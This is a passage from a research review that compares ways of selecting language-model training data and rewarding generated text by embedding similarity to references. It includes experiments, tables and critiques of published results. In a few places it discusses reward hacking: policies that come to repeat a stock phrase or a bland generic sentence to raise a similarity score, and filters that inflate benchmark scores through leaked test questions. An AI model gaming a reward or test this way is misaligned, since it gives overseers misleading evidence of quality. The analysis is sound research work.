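They tried to remove this bias by retraining the classifier on OpenOrca texts above a minimum length. But a figure caption reports that the bias survived changes to the OpenOrca side and disappeared only when they gave the classifier web texts as short as OpenOrca's. A classifier can't use length to tell two groups apart if both have the same lengths. They plot the accuracy of models trained on the corrected selections but draw no conclusion from it, so it is unclear whether removing the bias improved the data. A developer who uses plain cosine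 similarity to a frozen encoder's embeddings has no web sample to adjust, and would have to compare candidates only with others of similar length.

Filters can also favour some people's writing over others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) ran a GPT-3-style filter on articles from American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. The filter's scores did not track factual accuracy. An expert set drawn from a narrow group of writers could favour some people's writing in the same way.

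### Text that resembles the tests

If a filter favours text that looks like exam questions, test scores can rise without the model getting better at much else. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) checked how four quality classifiers treat such text in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English language models. They made 35 documents, each containing one benchmark question and its answer, and mixed them with 99,965 ordinary web documents. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They then ranked all 100,000 documents with each classifier.

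The classifier from DCLM, a public project on filtering training data, put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. It was trained to separate general web text from two trusted sources: computer-generated instructions with answers, and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. A short question with a direct answer looks much like both. A classifier for educational value also ranked the benchmark questions consistently high. The team that ran the comparison trained its own classifier on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and other general qualities, and it did not noticeably favour the questions.

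Keeping the top 5% of the 100,000 documents by DCLM score would retain all 25 MMLU and GSM8K questions, making their share 20 times as high. Real test questions leak onto the web, and Godey and colleagues found one educational site that carried a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering section. A filter can therefore concentrate leaked questions in the training data, and a model can then score higher by remembering the answers.

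How much this happens in practice is harder to tell. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers used the DCLM classifier, but for only 1% in its predecessor's data, which was filtered with a different classifier. Some of the matches are false positives, because wording such as "Which of the following statements is true?" is common. OLMo-2 was 6.2 points more accurate on the matched questions than on the others. But one of the Gaperon models, trained on different data, had the same gap, so the matched questions may be easier, or may have leaked into that data too.

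The team also deliberately trained some models on test questions. This raised their benchmark scores to a competitive level but made their writing somewhat worse. Even when test questions made up 75% of the training mix, the models scored only moderately higher than comparable open ones. Leaked questions make up a far smaller share of filtered web text, so they are unlikely to explain a large gain on their own.

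Some of the gain probably comes from the form and subject of the text rather than from leaked answers. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. The Gaperon models trained mainly on text chosen for its linguistic quality did poorly on benchmarks but tended to beat their competitors when a language model judged their writing. The benchmarks would have misled a developer who wanted good prose, but not one who wanted correct answers to exam questions.

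### Aiming at the tests on purpose

Some developers openly use benchmark examples as their references, and this has produced the most favourable evidence for embedding similarity in pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from a team at Apple, introduced benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). BETR embeds the benchmark examples and a sample of web documents, then scores each document by its similarity to the examples. Comparing billions of documents with every example would take too much compute, so BETR trains a classifier to predict the score and uses it to rank the whole pool.

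BETR is closer to a similarity reward than the filters above because its references define the score directly, without an intermediate trusted corpus. It also uses far more references than a small expert set has. With over 14,000 examples, a document reached the top 10% only if it was among the 0.002% of documents ranked closest to at least one example. Without overlap, these groups would have covered 14,000 × 0.002% = 28% of the documents, so they must overlap considerably. With just 50 references and no overlap, each group would have to contain the nearest 0.2% of documents to fill the same 10%. That is 100 times as many documents per reference, so the filter would have to accept texts much less like any of the references.

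The models got better at the target tasks. Nait Saada and colleagues, also working at Apple, describe the result as higher performance on the targeted benchmark but less generality. That could be a good tradeoff for a developer with a single well-defined task.

In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used similarity in a smaller role. They wanted to identify, at each training step, the web texts that would most improve the model on a set of benchmarks. The benchmark questions gave an erratic signal because they differ so much from web text, so the researchers used similar web documents in their place. They scored documents by their maximum cosine similarity to any benchmark example and collected the highest-scoring ones until they had 30 million tokens. If they searched their whole pool of 3 trillion tokens, they kept about one part in 100,000.

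This collection serves as a yardstick for choosing the training data. At each step, OPUS scores a batch of candidate texts by

score = η (u · g) − η² (u · G)

Here u is the change that the candidate would make to the model's weights, g is the direction of change that would help the model predict the yardstick documents, G is the sum of the changes from candidates already selected, and η is the learning rate. The first term favours candidates that push the model in a helpful direction, and the second penalises those that repeat the changes from candidates already selected. The method then picks half of the candidates at random, giving those with higher scores a greater chance of selection.

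For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens, OPUS raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 40.29 with random selection to 41.75. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.2 points for this model size in their headline figure. Selection added only 4.7% to the compute. In another experiment, OPUS chose from web pages rated middling for educational value, while the competing methods used higher-rated pages. OPUS still had the highest average, 44.99.

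All ten benchmarks supplied examples for the similarity search, so these averages are weak evidence about other tasks. They also don't show how much of the gain comes from similarity and how much from measuring the effect on the model. Still, combining the two seems sensible, because similarity only has to find text of roughly the right kind, which encoders do well, and the measured effect on the model determines which texts to train on. A bad text in the set used for that measurement slightly shifts an average over many documents, whereas a plain similarity reward would put the same text straight into the training set.

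### Filtering when compute is plentiful

Filtering saves compute by concentrating training on better text, but it also discards information. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which effect matters more when a developer can keep increasing model size and training time until the model stops improving. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three used simple rules about language, repetition and common English words. A fourth, RefinedWeb, combined these with similar rules and kept 13% of the text. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, also removed duplicates and applied the DCLM classifier, leaving 2.1%.

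They trained models of different sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text, and measured their loss on three other text collections. For models of 330 million parameters and above, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. A model of 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters, and there was no sign that longer training would change this. At 330 million parameters, even adding documents with their words in random order lowered the loss, perhaps because related words still appeared near one another.

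Of the filters tested, only DCLM-Baseline selects text by its resemblance to a trusted corpus, and it left just 14 million tokens of the sample, too few to train a large model. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. Models that were large enough and had enough training still did better with the unfiltered sample.

Filtering is still useful today, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to remain important wherever compute is scarce. With a one-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, about three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current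 training runs, and the pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

Researchers agree less about how strict a filter should be at intermediate scales. The Apple team found that larger models need looser filtering. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend of this kind with their classifier once they allowed for noise. They suspect the results differ because the Apple result relies on extrapolation.

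In the opening case, the developer has to choose 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs because the training run can't fit more. If there were enough compute to train on all of them, the developer would need to compare that run with one on the selected pairs before crediting any gain to the similarity score.

Mohri and colleagues do expect lasting harm from text that is wrong but otherwise looks like good data. They found little of it for the exam subjects they checked. In astronomy, for example, their search found an average of 2.03 documents per question that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. A set of model-written answers could easily contain a larger share of such text.

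They also give a simple condition for when a filter helps against such errors. Suppose a model answers a question by weighing the training examples most similar to it, and a share P of that weight falls on examples with the right answer. If a filter keeps a fraction c of the right examples and w of the wrong ones, the new share is

P · c / [P · c + (1 − P) · w]

Filtering raises the share of right examples only if the filter keeps right examples at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the share starts at 0.9, a filter that keeps right examples five times as often as wrong ones raises it to 0.98. If fluent wrong answers resemble the references so closely that the filter keeps them three times as often as right ones, the share falls to 0.75. A similarity score that captures only the topic keeps both at the same rate, so the share stays at 0.9 however strictly the developer selects.

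## Experiments that select fine-tuning data by similarity to a small target set

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, usually instructions with responses. Experiments at this stage are closest to the opening case because most of their reference sets hold between eight and a few hundred examples. Ivison and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, which included the two encoders from the first section, GTR-base and NV-Embed-v2. The best selector in that comparison also ranks by cosine similarity, but it doesn't use a sentence encoder.

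### Similarity from a language model's own states

That selector, RDS+, takes its embeddings from an ordinary language model that nobody trained to compare texts. In the main experiments this was Llama 2 7B, the same model that Ivison and colleagues then fine-tuned. The model's last layer produces a vector hᵢ for each token i, and RDS+ averages these vectors with weights that grow along the text:

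embedding = Σ wᵢ hᵢ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

and L is the number of tokens. In a text of four tokens the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and in a long text the second half gets about three quarters of the weight. The model reads from left to right, so the vector for a late token can reflect everything before it, while the vector for an early token reflects very little. Because the response comes after the instruction, the weighting also favours the response.

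On a pool of 200,000 items, models trained on the selected data averaged 46.4 over seven tests. Equal weights gave 45.8, and using only the final token gave 45.4. Embedding the instruction without the response gave 43.2, the lowest of these four variants. The 46.4 is slightly inflated because the same scores guided the choice of weighting, but even equal weights scored more than three points above both encoders.

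For a single test, the selector fills places by round-robin over the references, so each of the eight GSM8K references fills about 1,250 of 10,000 places. When one selection serves several tests, a candidate's score for each test is its highest cosine with any of that test's references, and the selector cycles through the tests. Averaging the scores across tests instead lowered the result from 50.9 to 47.9. Cosines are generally higher with the GSM8K references than with those for AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, so GSM8K dominates the average.

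The table shows the results when the selectors chose 10,000 items for each test from the full pool of 5.8 million. The "Random" column averages three runs that drew equally from each data source, and the other columns come from single runs.

| Test | References | Random | GTR-base | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | 16.5 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 9 | 50.9 | 45.5 | 54.9 |
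| HumanEval (programming) | 16 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 32.4 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended chat) | 50 | 29.0 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 81 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 285 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 500 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| Average | | 41.1 | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Two thirds of RDS+'s lead over GTR-base comes from TydiQA and AlpacaEval, and the two methods are level on BBH and SQuAD. When the pool grew from 200,000 items to 5.8 million, RDS+ improved on all seven tests. GTR-base improved about as much on average, but its TydiQA score fell from 52.4 to 45.5, well below random selection, while its GSM8K score rose from 20.2 to 29.9. So an encoder that works well under strong selection pressure for one target may not for another.

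Selecting data with scores that don't use the references did worse than random selection. Choosing the items that were hardest for the model to predict averaged 30.4, and choosing items of medium difficulty averaged 38.9. IFD, which measures how much the instruction helps the model predict the response, averaged 35.8. The gradient-based LESS reached 44.2 on the small pool, between the encoders and RDS+, but it needed too much compute to run on the large pool.

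### Larger selections and their cost

Ivison and colleagues also selected 326,000 items, about 6% of the pool, to train a single model for all seven tests. RDS+ averaged 50.9, GTR-base 48.0, balanced random selection 47.5 and NV-Embed-v2 45.3. GTR-base's lead over random selection shrank from 5.3 points to 0.5, and RDS+'s from 9.4 to 3.4. The larger budget may not be the only reason, since one model was now used for all seven tests.

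RDS+ beat Tülu 2 (49.5), a mixture of the same size that people assembled from the same sources. It matched training on the entire pool (50.8) and surpassed it when selecting more than a million items. With a different pool of 4.8 million items and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1 against 74.7 for balanced random selection.

These gains take a lot of compute. Running a model on a token takes about a third as much as training on it, so scoring 5.8 million items with a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 100 times as much as training that model for two passes over 10,000 of them. The ratio is about three for a selection of 326,000, and would be about the same in the opening case. The formula Ivison and colleagues use gives ratios twice as large. They found that RDS+ was worth its extra compute only for selections of about 326,000 items or more.

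Scoring the data with a smaller model takes less compute. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer from another model family, eight fine-tuned models averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 when Llama 2 7B did the scoring and 62.4 when a 70-billion-parameter model did. RDS+ therefore doesn't seem to depend on using the same model for scoring and fine-tuning.

### Whitening and projection

Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* that embeddings like those of RDS+ are highly redundant. In a pilot experiment, they replaced every coordinate of the pool's embeddings with its sign, +1 or −1. The selection hardly changed, and the trained model scored 87.72 on GSM8K, compared with 87.64 with the original embeddings.

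One of Shu and colleagues' two remedies is whitening, which subtracts the average embedding, rotates the axes so that the coordinates no longer correlate, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose the embeddings average (10, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 and no correlation. A reference lies at (12, 0) and two candidates at (8, 0) and (12, 0.5). Both candidates have a cosine of almost exactly 1 with the reference, because all three have a large first coordinate, and the candidate at (8, 0) ranks slightly ahead. Whitening moves the reference to (1, 0) and the candidates to (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which changes their cosines to −1 and 0.71 and reverses the order. Shu and colleagues keep only the 512 or 1,024 of 4,096 directions in which the original embeddings varied most.

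The other remedy uses the last 18 layers of a language model instead of one. It multiplies each layer's vector by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces the number of dimensions but roughly preserves the angles between vectors, and then joins the 18 results into one embedding. The random numbers add no information, so any gain has to come from the extra layers or from the newer model (Qwen3-8B instead of Llama 2 7B).

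The researchers selected training data from 2 million items, trained a 16-billion-parameter model, and averaged its scores over five runs and four tests. For whitening, they report the score from whichever of the two sizes did better on each test. The rows for a fixed size average their separate results for that size.

| Selection | 70,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
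| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Projected layers | 83.26 | 83.31 |
| Whitening, better size for each test | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| Whitening, 512 directions | 83.27 | 82.00 |
| Whitening, 1,024 directions | 82.97 | 83.16 |

Training on all 2 million items gave a score of 83.25. The main result for whitening is 0.7 points higher, but it depends on choosing the size after seeing the test scores. With the size fixed in advance, whitening scores between 0.5 points below and 0.7 points above random selection. The projected layers show a small but consistent gain of about 0.7 points at both budgets.

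It is more surprising that RDS+ did no better than random selection. The most likely explanation is the difference between the data pools. Two collections make up 94% of the 5.8 million items that Ivison and colleagues used, so a selector can gain a lot just by finding the other kinds of data. Shu and colleagues started from a balanced set that a developer had already prepared for fine-tuning, and random selection from such a set is much harder to beat.

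They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 40,000 items from another prepared mixture. RDS+ again tied with random selection, at about 67.6, and the projected layers reached 69.7. Selecting the longest responses gave 73.6. With the 16-billion-parameter model, that method had been by far the worst, eight points below random.

### References for a task and references for quality

The reference sets so far come from the tests themselves or from closely matching material. Ivison and colleagues used two reference sets unrelated to their seven tests. WildChat is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and Arena Hard is a set of demanding open-ended requests. This is closer to the case where experts supply examples of good work in general.

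When selecting 326,000 items, RDS+ scored an average of 47.8 with WildChat as the reference set, about the same as balanced random selection. With Arena Hard it scored 50.4, nearly as high as with references from the tests. Ivison and colleagues take this to suggest that a high-quality reference set generalises well to unseen tasks. But the whole gain over random selection came from GSM8K (36.2 against 21.8), AlpacaEval (59.4 against 43.2) and, to a small extent, TydiQA. On the tests other than GSM8K and AlpacaEval, selection with Arena Hard averaged 51.4, against 53.5 for random selection.

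Their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B counts more heavily against the claim. Selection by similarity to Arena Hard averaged 67.3, while balanced random selection averaged 74.7. AlpacaEval rose from 72.4 to 84.5, the best score of any selection in that comparison, but TydiQA fell from 68.8 to 49.4 and SQuAD from 87.4 to 66.3. Some of the SQuAD loss may reflect style, because its scoring penalises correct but wordy answers. Arena Hard still worked as a reference set for open-ended chat, but a developer who checked only a chat test would have picked the worst selection overall.

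Even examples that experts are right to rate highly may be poor training data for a particular model. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected several responses to each instruction from different models and kept those with valid answers. They then trained Mistral 7B on the responses to which it already assigned the highest probability. Mistral averaged 36.3 on programming and mathematics tests, against 32.7 when trained on responses from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the group. A similarity reward could not detect this difference if the expert examples reflect only how well a response reads.

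### Likelihood instead of similarity

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDAS*, keep the small reference set but compare probabilities rather than embeddings. Their references are 400 programming problems, or 1,144 worked examples in mathematics. They place a short series of trainable vectors, called a prefix, in front of the text and adjust it until a language model finds the references as probable as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed. Each candidate y then gets

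score = p(y | prefix) / p(y)

and they keep those that score above 1. Like the embedding classifier in the first section, this score divides by how common a text is, so boilerplate code that is probable with or without the prefix can still drop out.

The comparison used 750,000 items selected from 1.8 million programming items and 70,000 selected from 220,000 mathematics items. TSDS, the embedding method in the comparison, is designed to match the reference set as a whole and discourage near-duplicates. These are the average scores after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

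| Selection | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| LAMDAS | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| LESS | 42.9 | 31.1 |
| TSDS | 39.9 | 26.4 |
| All data | 37.3 | 27.2 |
| Random | 35.0 | 27.0 |

Embedding similarity helped with programming but not with mathematics, except that TSDS beat random selection in mathematics for a 32-billion-parameter model (45.5 against 39.3). The programming gains extended to several tests outside the benchmark that supplied the references.

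However, the best 7-billion-parameter model in this experiment scored only 39.8 on GSM8K, while Shu and colleagues reached 75.9 by fine-tuning a model of the same family and size on random data. Something in Wu and colleagues' training or testing procedure probably lowered the scores. If so, part of LAMDAS's advantage could come from data that happen to teach the expected answer format. Two of the four mathematics tests also have only 30 and 49 questions.

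Wu and colleagues also varied the threshold, making this one of the few fine-tuning experiments on selection pressure. Results were best when they kept about 30% of the data and worse at 50%, 10% and 5%. They attribute the decline at strict thresholds to lost diversity. But a stricter threshold also left fewer items to train on, so the decline doesn't show that the highest-scoring items were worse.

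### Embedding metrics against human-labelled tests

*RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various proxies predict the value of training data. Six language models generated labelled texts for three classification tasks in eleven languages. For each of the 33 combinations of task and language, a small classifier was trained on each model's texts and tested on human-labelled texts. The proxies were used to predict which model's texts would produce the best classifier.

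Cegin and colleagues propose RoSE, a proxy that trains a classifier on one model's texts and tests it on the texts of the other five. It correlated with the results on human-labelled data at about 0.6 on average. Two of the other proxies use embeddings. The average cosine distance between texts with the same label measures variety, and the silhouette score measures how cleanly the texts cluster by label. Cegin and colleagues plot the correlations for these two without stating the values, but they describe the silhouette score's correlation as weak or even negative and cosine distance as sometimes effective but inconsistent.

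Their results on the choice of generator are more precise. The last column gives the average of their figures for the eleven languages, in points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Proxy | Best generator found, out of 33 | Average loss against the best |
|---|---|---|
| RoSE | 20 | 0.8 |
| Number of parameters | 12 | 2.5 |
| Average cosine distance | 7 | 4.2 |
| Random choice | 5 | 4.6 |
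| Silhouette score | 4 | 6.7 |

Cosine distance was barely better than chance. The silhouette score was worse, perhaps because texts that cluster very cleanly are stereotyped and leave out the borderline cases that a classifier needs. The study shows that embeddings can be a poor guide to training value, but it doesn't test a similarity reward, because both proxies compare generated texts with one another rather than with expert examples.

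### The number of references

The theory section estimated that sampling error matters little for a centroid score beyond a few dozen independent references. The results of Ivison and colleagues fit that estimate. RDS+ gained most over random selection on AlpacaEval, with 50 references, and on GSM8K, with only eight, while it gained about two points on MMLU, with 285. But the tests differ in much more than the number of references. GSM8K problems are all similar, so a few are enough to identify the kind of data that helps, while MMLU covers 57 subjects.

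Cegin and colleagues compared using ten human examples per label with using none on the same tasks. The examples went into the prompts of the models that wrote the training texts, so they guided generation rather than selection. Without them, the classifiers' F1 fell by 8.45 points on average, and three other proxies became better than RoSE at picking a generator. A few human examples clearly helped, but comparing ten with none doesn't show how much a fiftieth example would add.

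A direct test would draw random subsets of, say, 5, 25 and 50 from the 500 SQuAD references, use each to select 10,000 items, and repeat with new subsets. The variation between subsets of the same size would show how much the results depend on which examples the experts supplied.

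## Reinforcement learning with similarity rewards for generated text

Unlike a selector, a policy that generates text isn't limited to the texts in a pool. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 pieces, and people have written only a tiny fraction of them.

Reinforcement learning can also reach very rare texts in small steps. Suppose a stock phrase raises the similarity score a little each time it appears, and a model starts out using it in one sentence out of a hundred. If the sentences are independent, only one five-sentence answer in 10 billion has the phrase in every sentence, so a pool of 100,000 answers almost certainly doesn't contain one. But training rewards answers that use the phrase once, which makes it more common, so answers that use it twice begin to appear. After enough updates, the model may use it in every sentence. Such failures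 show what strong optimisation can do to a similarity reward, but they overstate the risk for a selector with a fixed pool.

The successes are also limited evidence that similarity rewards would work for selecting training data, because most of the experiments below compare each output with a reference answer to the same prompt. A selector compares its candidates with 50 examples that answer other prompts, and similarity to those examples is much weaker evidence that a candidate is right.

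### Similarity to a reference answer

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to predict each reference answer word by word. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) replaced this with reinforcement learning in *RLSR*. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reference answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 prompts from each of two instruction datasets, Tulu and Infinity.

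The smaller of the two encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 33 million parameters and processed only the first 512 tokens of an answer. The larger, Qwen3-Embedding, has 8 billion parameters and processed the whole answer. A precautionary penalty subtracted 1 from the reward when an answer repeated a long passage, although training was also stable without it.

The table gives results with the small encoder. AlpacaEval, the open-ended chat test from the previous section, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

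| Model and data | AlpacaEval: fine-tuning | AlpacaEval: similarity reward | AlpacaEval: both in turn | IFEval: fine-tuning | IFEval: similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Tulu | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 58.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen 7B, Tulu | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 32B, Tulu | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 8B, Infinity | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 46.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 7B, Infinity | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
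| Qwen 32B, Infinity | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 | 64.3 | 67.2 |

Neither test uses the encoder, so these scores are independent of the reward. They show improvement, though less consistently than the paper claims. On AlpacaEval, the similarity reward beat fine-tuning in four of the six cases with the small encoder and in five with the large one. Some of the gain comes from the adjustment for length. For Qwen 7B on Tulu, the rewarded model's answers were much shorter (an average length of 933, against 1,508). Without the adjustment, its lead shrinks from 8.1 points to 1.4, and the paper's headline result changes from 26.3 against 21.0 to 22.6 against 19.6.

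IFEval tests instruction following more directly, and fine-tuning won there in four of the six cases, by a very large margin for Llama. Cosine similarity hardly changes when an answer breaks a word limit, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same reward helped when Wang and colleagues applied it after fine-tuning. It raised Llama's IFEval score on Tulu from 58.4 to 62.7 and Qwen 32B's from 68.2 to 75.5. Perhaps the reward can strengthen a behaviour that some of the eight answers already show, but the untrained Llama model obeyed such instructions too rarely for this to help much.

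Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks, including IFEval. By their count, the small-encoder reward beat fine-tuning on 9 to 16 of them, depending on the model and data, often because fine-tuning lowered the model's score. On MMLU, Llama scored 65.4 before training, 57.0 after fine-tuning on Tulu and 65.0 after training on the similarity reward. On other tests, the reward clearly improved on the starting model. For example, it raised Llama's GSM8K score from 49.8 to 59.7, slightly above the 58.6 from fine-tuning.

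The fine-tuning baseline may be weaker than necessary. The researchers ran it on different software and used one learning rate for all models, whereas they tuned the rates for reinforcement learning. They also report benchmark scores only for finished models, so it is unclear whether quality was still rising when training ended or had already peaked.

### Similarity to a stronger model's output

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, took the references from a stronger model instead of from people. GPT-4o-mini, the "parent", answered every prompt once, and GPT-2, a much weaker "child" from 2019, learned with PPO to produce something similar. The reward was

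reward = max(0, cos(parent's output, child's output))^α

where an α above 1 widens the gap between good and very good matches. With α at 4, for example, a cosine of 0.9 earns 0.66 and a cosine of 0.7 earns 0.24.

The five short tasks were naming the colour that two others make when mixed, giving an antonym, putting a word in a category, copying a text exactly, and turning a positive sentence into a negative one. The baseline used the same training procedure but gave a reward of 1 to outputs that passed a correctness check and 0 to all others. Across 100,000 outputs per task, the baseline's reward stayed near zero because GPT-2 almost never produced a correct output by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The similarity reward rose on all five tasks, reaching between 0.7 and 0.8 for antonyms.

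This shows that a graded reward is easier to optimize than an all-or-nothing one, but not that the child model learned the tasks, because Plashchinsky reports only the reward and two training diagnostics. Every task already had a correctness check, and running it on the outputs of the similarity-trained models would have shown whether they had learned the tasks.

Some tasks give reason for doubt. An exact copy earns a reward of 1 whatever α is, but the average reward for copying settled between 0.6 and 0.8. That average is possible whether most outputs were exact copies or none were. Antonyms are difficult for word vectors because words like "hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences. If their vectors are close, a model could earn a good reward by repeating the adjective in the prompt.

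On the last task, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the randomness of the outputs fell almost to zero. The child may have found a single bland, negative sentence close to the centre of the parent's answers, much as the Kaggle competitors did with "Improve the text to this." Plashchinsky acknowledges that generic or templated responses might score well, but we can't tell from the reported curves whether this happened.

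### A threshold and a check on language

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, report much fuller results. They wanted to teach Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines without damaging its other abilities. They adapted an encoder to the task by training it on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning, then froze it. After brief fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which taught the model to produce usable output, they trained it with the reward

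R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

where s is the cosine similarity between output and reference, and τ is roughly the level that the brief fine-tuning had reached. With τ at 0.5, say, a cosine of 0.5 earns nothing, 0.75 earns 0.5 and 0.9 earns 0.8. The threshold removes any reward for moving from terrible to merely poor. It should also make sticky tokens useless whenever the level they pull towards is below τ.

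Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares eight outputs for the same prompt with one another. Since all eight translate the same text, they share a topic, and topic similarity mostly cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when a selector ranks a whole pool, because the examples can differ in topic.

Because the encoder treats Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning as alike, an output that mixes the two languages can still score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a simple check of the script, with the total reward

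R = 1.5 × R_sim + 1.0 × R_lang

where R_lang is 1 for output in one language and 0 for a mixture. They describe the check as a hard constraint, but the formula only adds a bonus. A mixed output with an R_sim of 0.8 earns 1.2, slightly more than the 1.15 for a consistent output with an R_sim of 0.1.

They say that without the check the model frequently mixed the languages, and they call this reward hacking, but their results look more like training that broke down. The only run they report without the check used a reward that combined embedding similarity with BLEU, a measure of word overlap. Its outputs had an average similarity of 0.23, against 0.62 for the same reward with the check. A policy that had hacked the similarity reward should have ended with a high similarity.

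The next table compares the similarity reward with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. Overlap is BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L, a related measure, for headlines. For the preferences, GPT-5.2 chose between the two models' outputs without being told which model produced which. The last column is the average score on CMRC, a Chinese reading comprehension test. This score should fall if the model has lost old abilities.

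| Task and training | Overlap | Similarity | Preferred by judge | CMRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, brief fine-tuning only | 0.395 | 0.559 | – | – |
| Translation, similarity reward | 0.452 | 0.716 | 33.5% | 47.0 |
| Translation, full fine-tuning | 0.601 | 0.828 | 59.2% | 41.8 |
| Headlines, brief fine-tuning only | 0.220 | 0.577 | – | – |
| Headlines, similarity reward | 0.253 | 0.640 | 51.2% | 45.1 |
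| Headlines, full fine-tuning | 0.310 | 0.650 | 35.1% | 44.2 |

The similarity column uses the same encoder that computed the reward, so it can't serve as an independent check, but the other three columns can. Word overlap rose on both tasks even though the reward didn't include it, which is good evidence that the outputs improved. Full fine-tuning produced better translations by every measure, but it lowered the CMRC score by about five points. For headlines, the judge preferred the model trained on the similarity reward, although fine-tuning scored higher on word overlap and the two scored nearly the same on similarity. Many headlines can suit one article, so closeness to one particular headline is a poor guide to quality.

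The model that never trained on the similarity reward had the higher similarity on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues used a very low learning rate and went through the data once, so the policy stopped well short of the highest reward it could have reached. Their results support using the reward with moderate optimization but don't show what would happen with much stronger optimization.

### A reward model trained on similarity rankings

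In the studies above the encoder scored every output directly. Lins and Xu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, used it only to produce training data for a separate reward model. Their questions came from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with web extracts and answers. For each question, Llama 3 8B wrote three short answers, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 measured how close each one was to the true answer. Three answers make three pairs, and in each pair the closer answer counts as the better one. They trained the reward model on these pairs with the loss

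loss = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse))

where R is the score that the reward model gives to an answer and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the better answer's score rises above the worse one's.

Once trained, the reward model needs only a question and an answer, so it can also score answers to questions that have no reference. However, the rankings discard how much the similarities differ. If three answers have cosines of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.30 with the reference answer, the pair of 0.81 and 0.80 counts as much as the pair of 0.80 and 0.30, even though the first difference is nearly meaningless. The reward model may learn to ignore such noise if it is random, but it will learn any consistent preference of the encoder.

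Lins and Xu then trained Llama 3 on this reward with PPO and compared the resulting model with the original and with a version that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Llama 3 | Fine-tuning | Similarity-ranked reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO with search results, cosine | 52.0 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| MS MARCO with search results, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
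| TriviaQA with search results, exact match | 66.9 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA without search results, exact match | 57.1 | 1.2 | 59.6 |
| TruthfulQA with search results, one correct choice | 40.9 | 36.6 | 41.4 |

The reward is again based on the cosine in the first row. Exact match on TriviaQA is a much better test, since it requires the right answer and the questions come from a different dataset. The gain of 10.5 points over the original model is the strongest evidence in this section that training on similarity can improve correctness. However, TriviaQA's answers are short, and there are few ways for a short answer to be very close to the true one and still be wrong.

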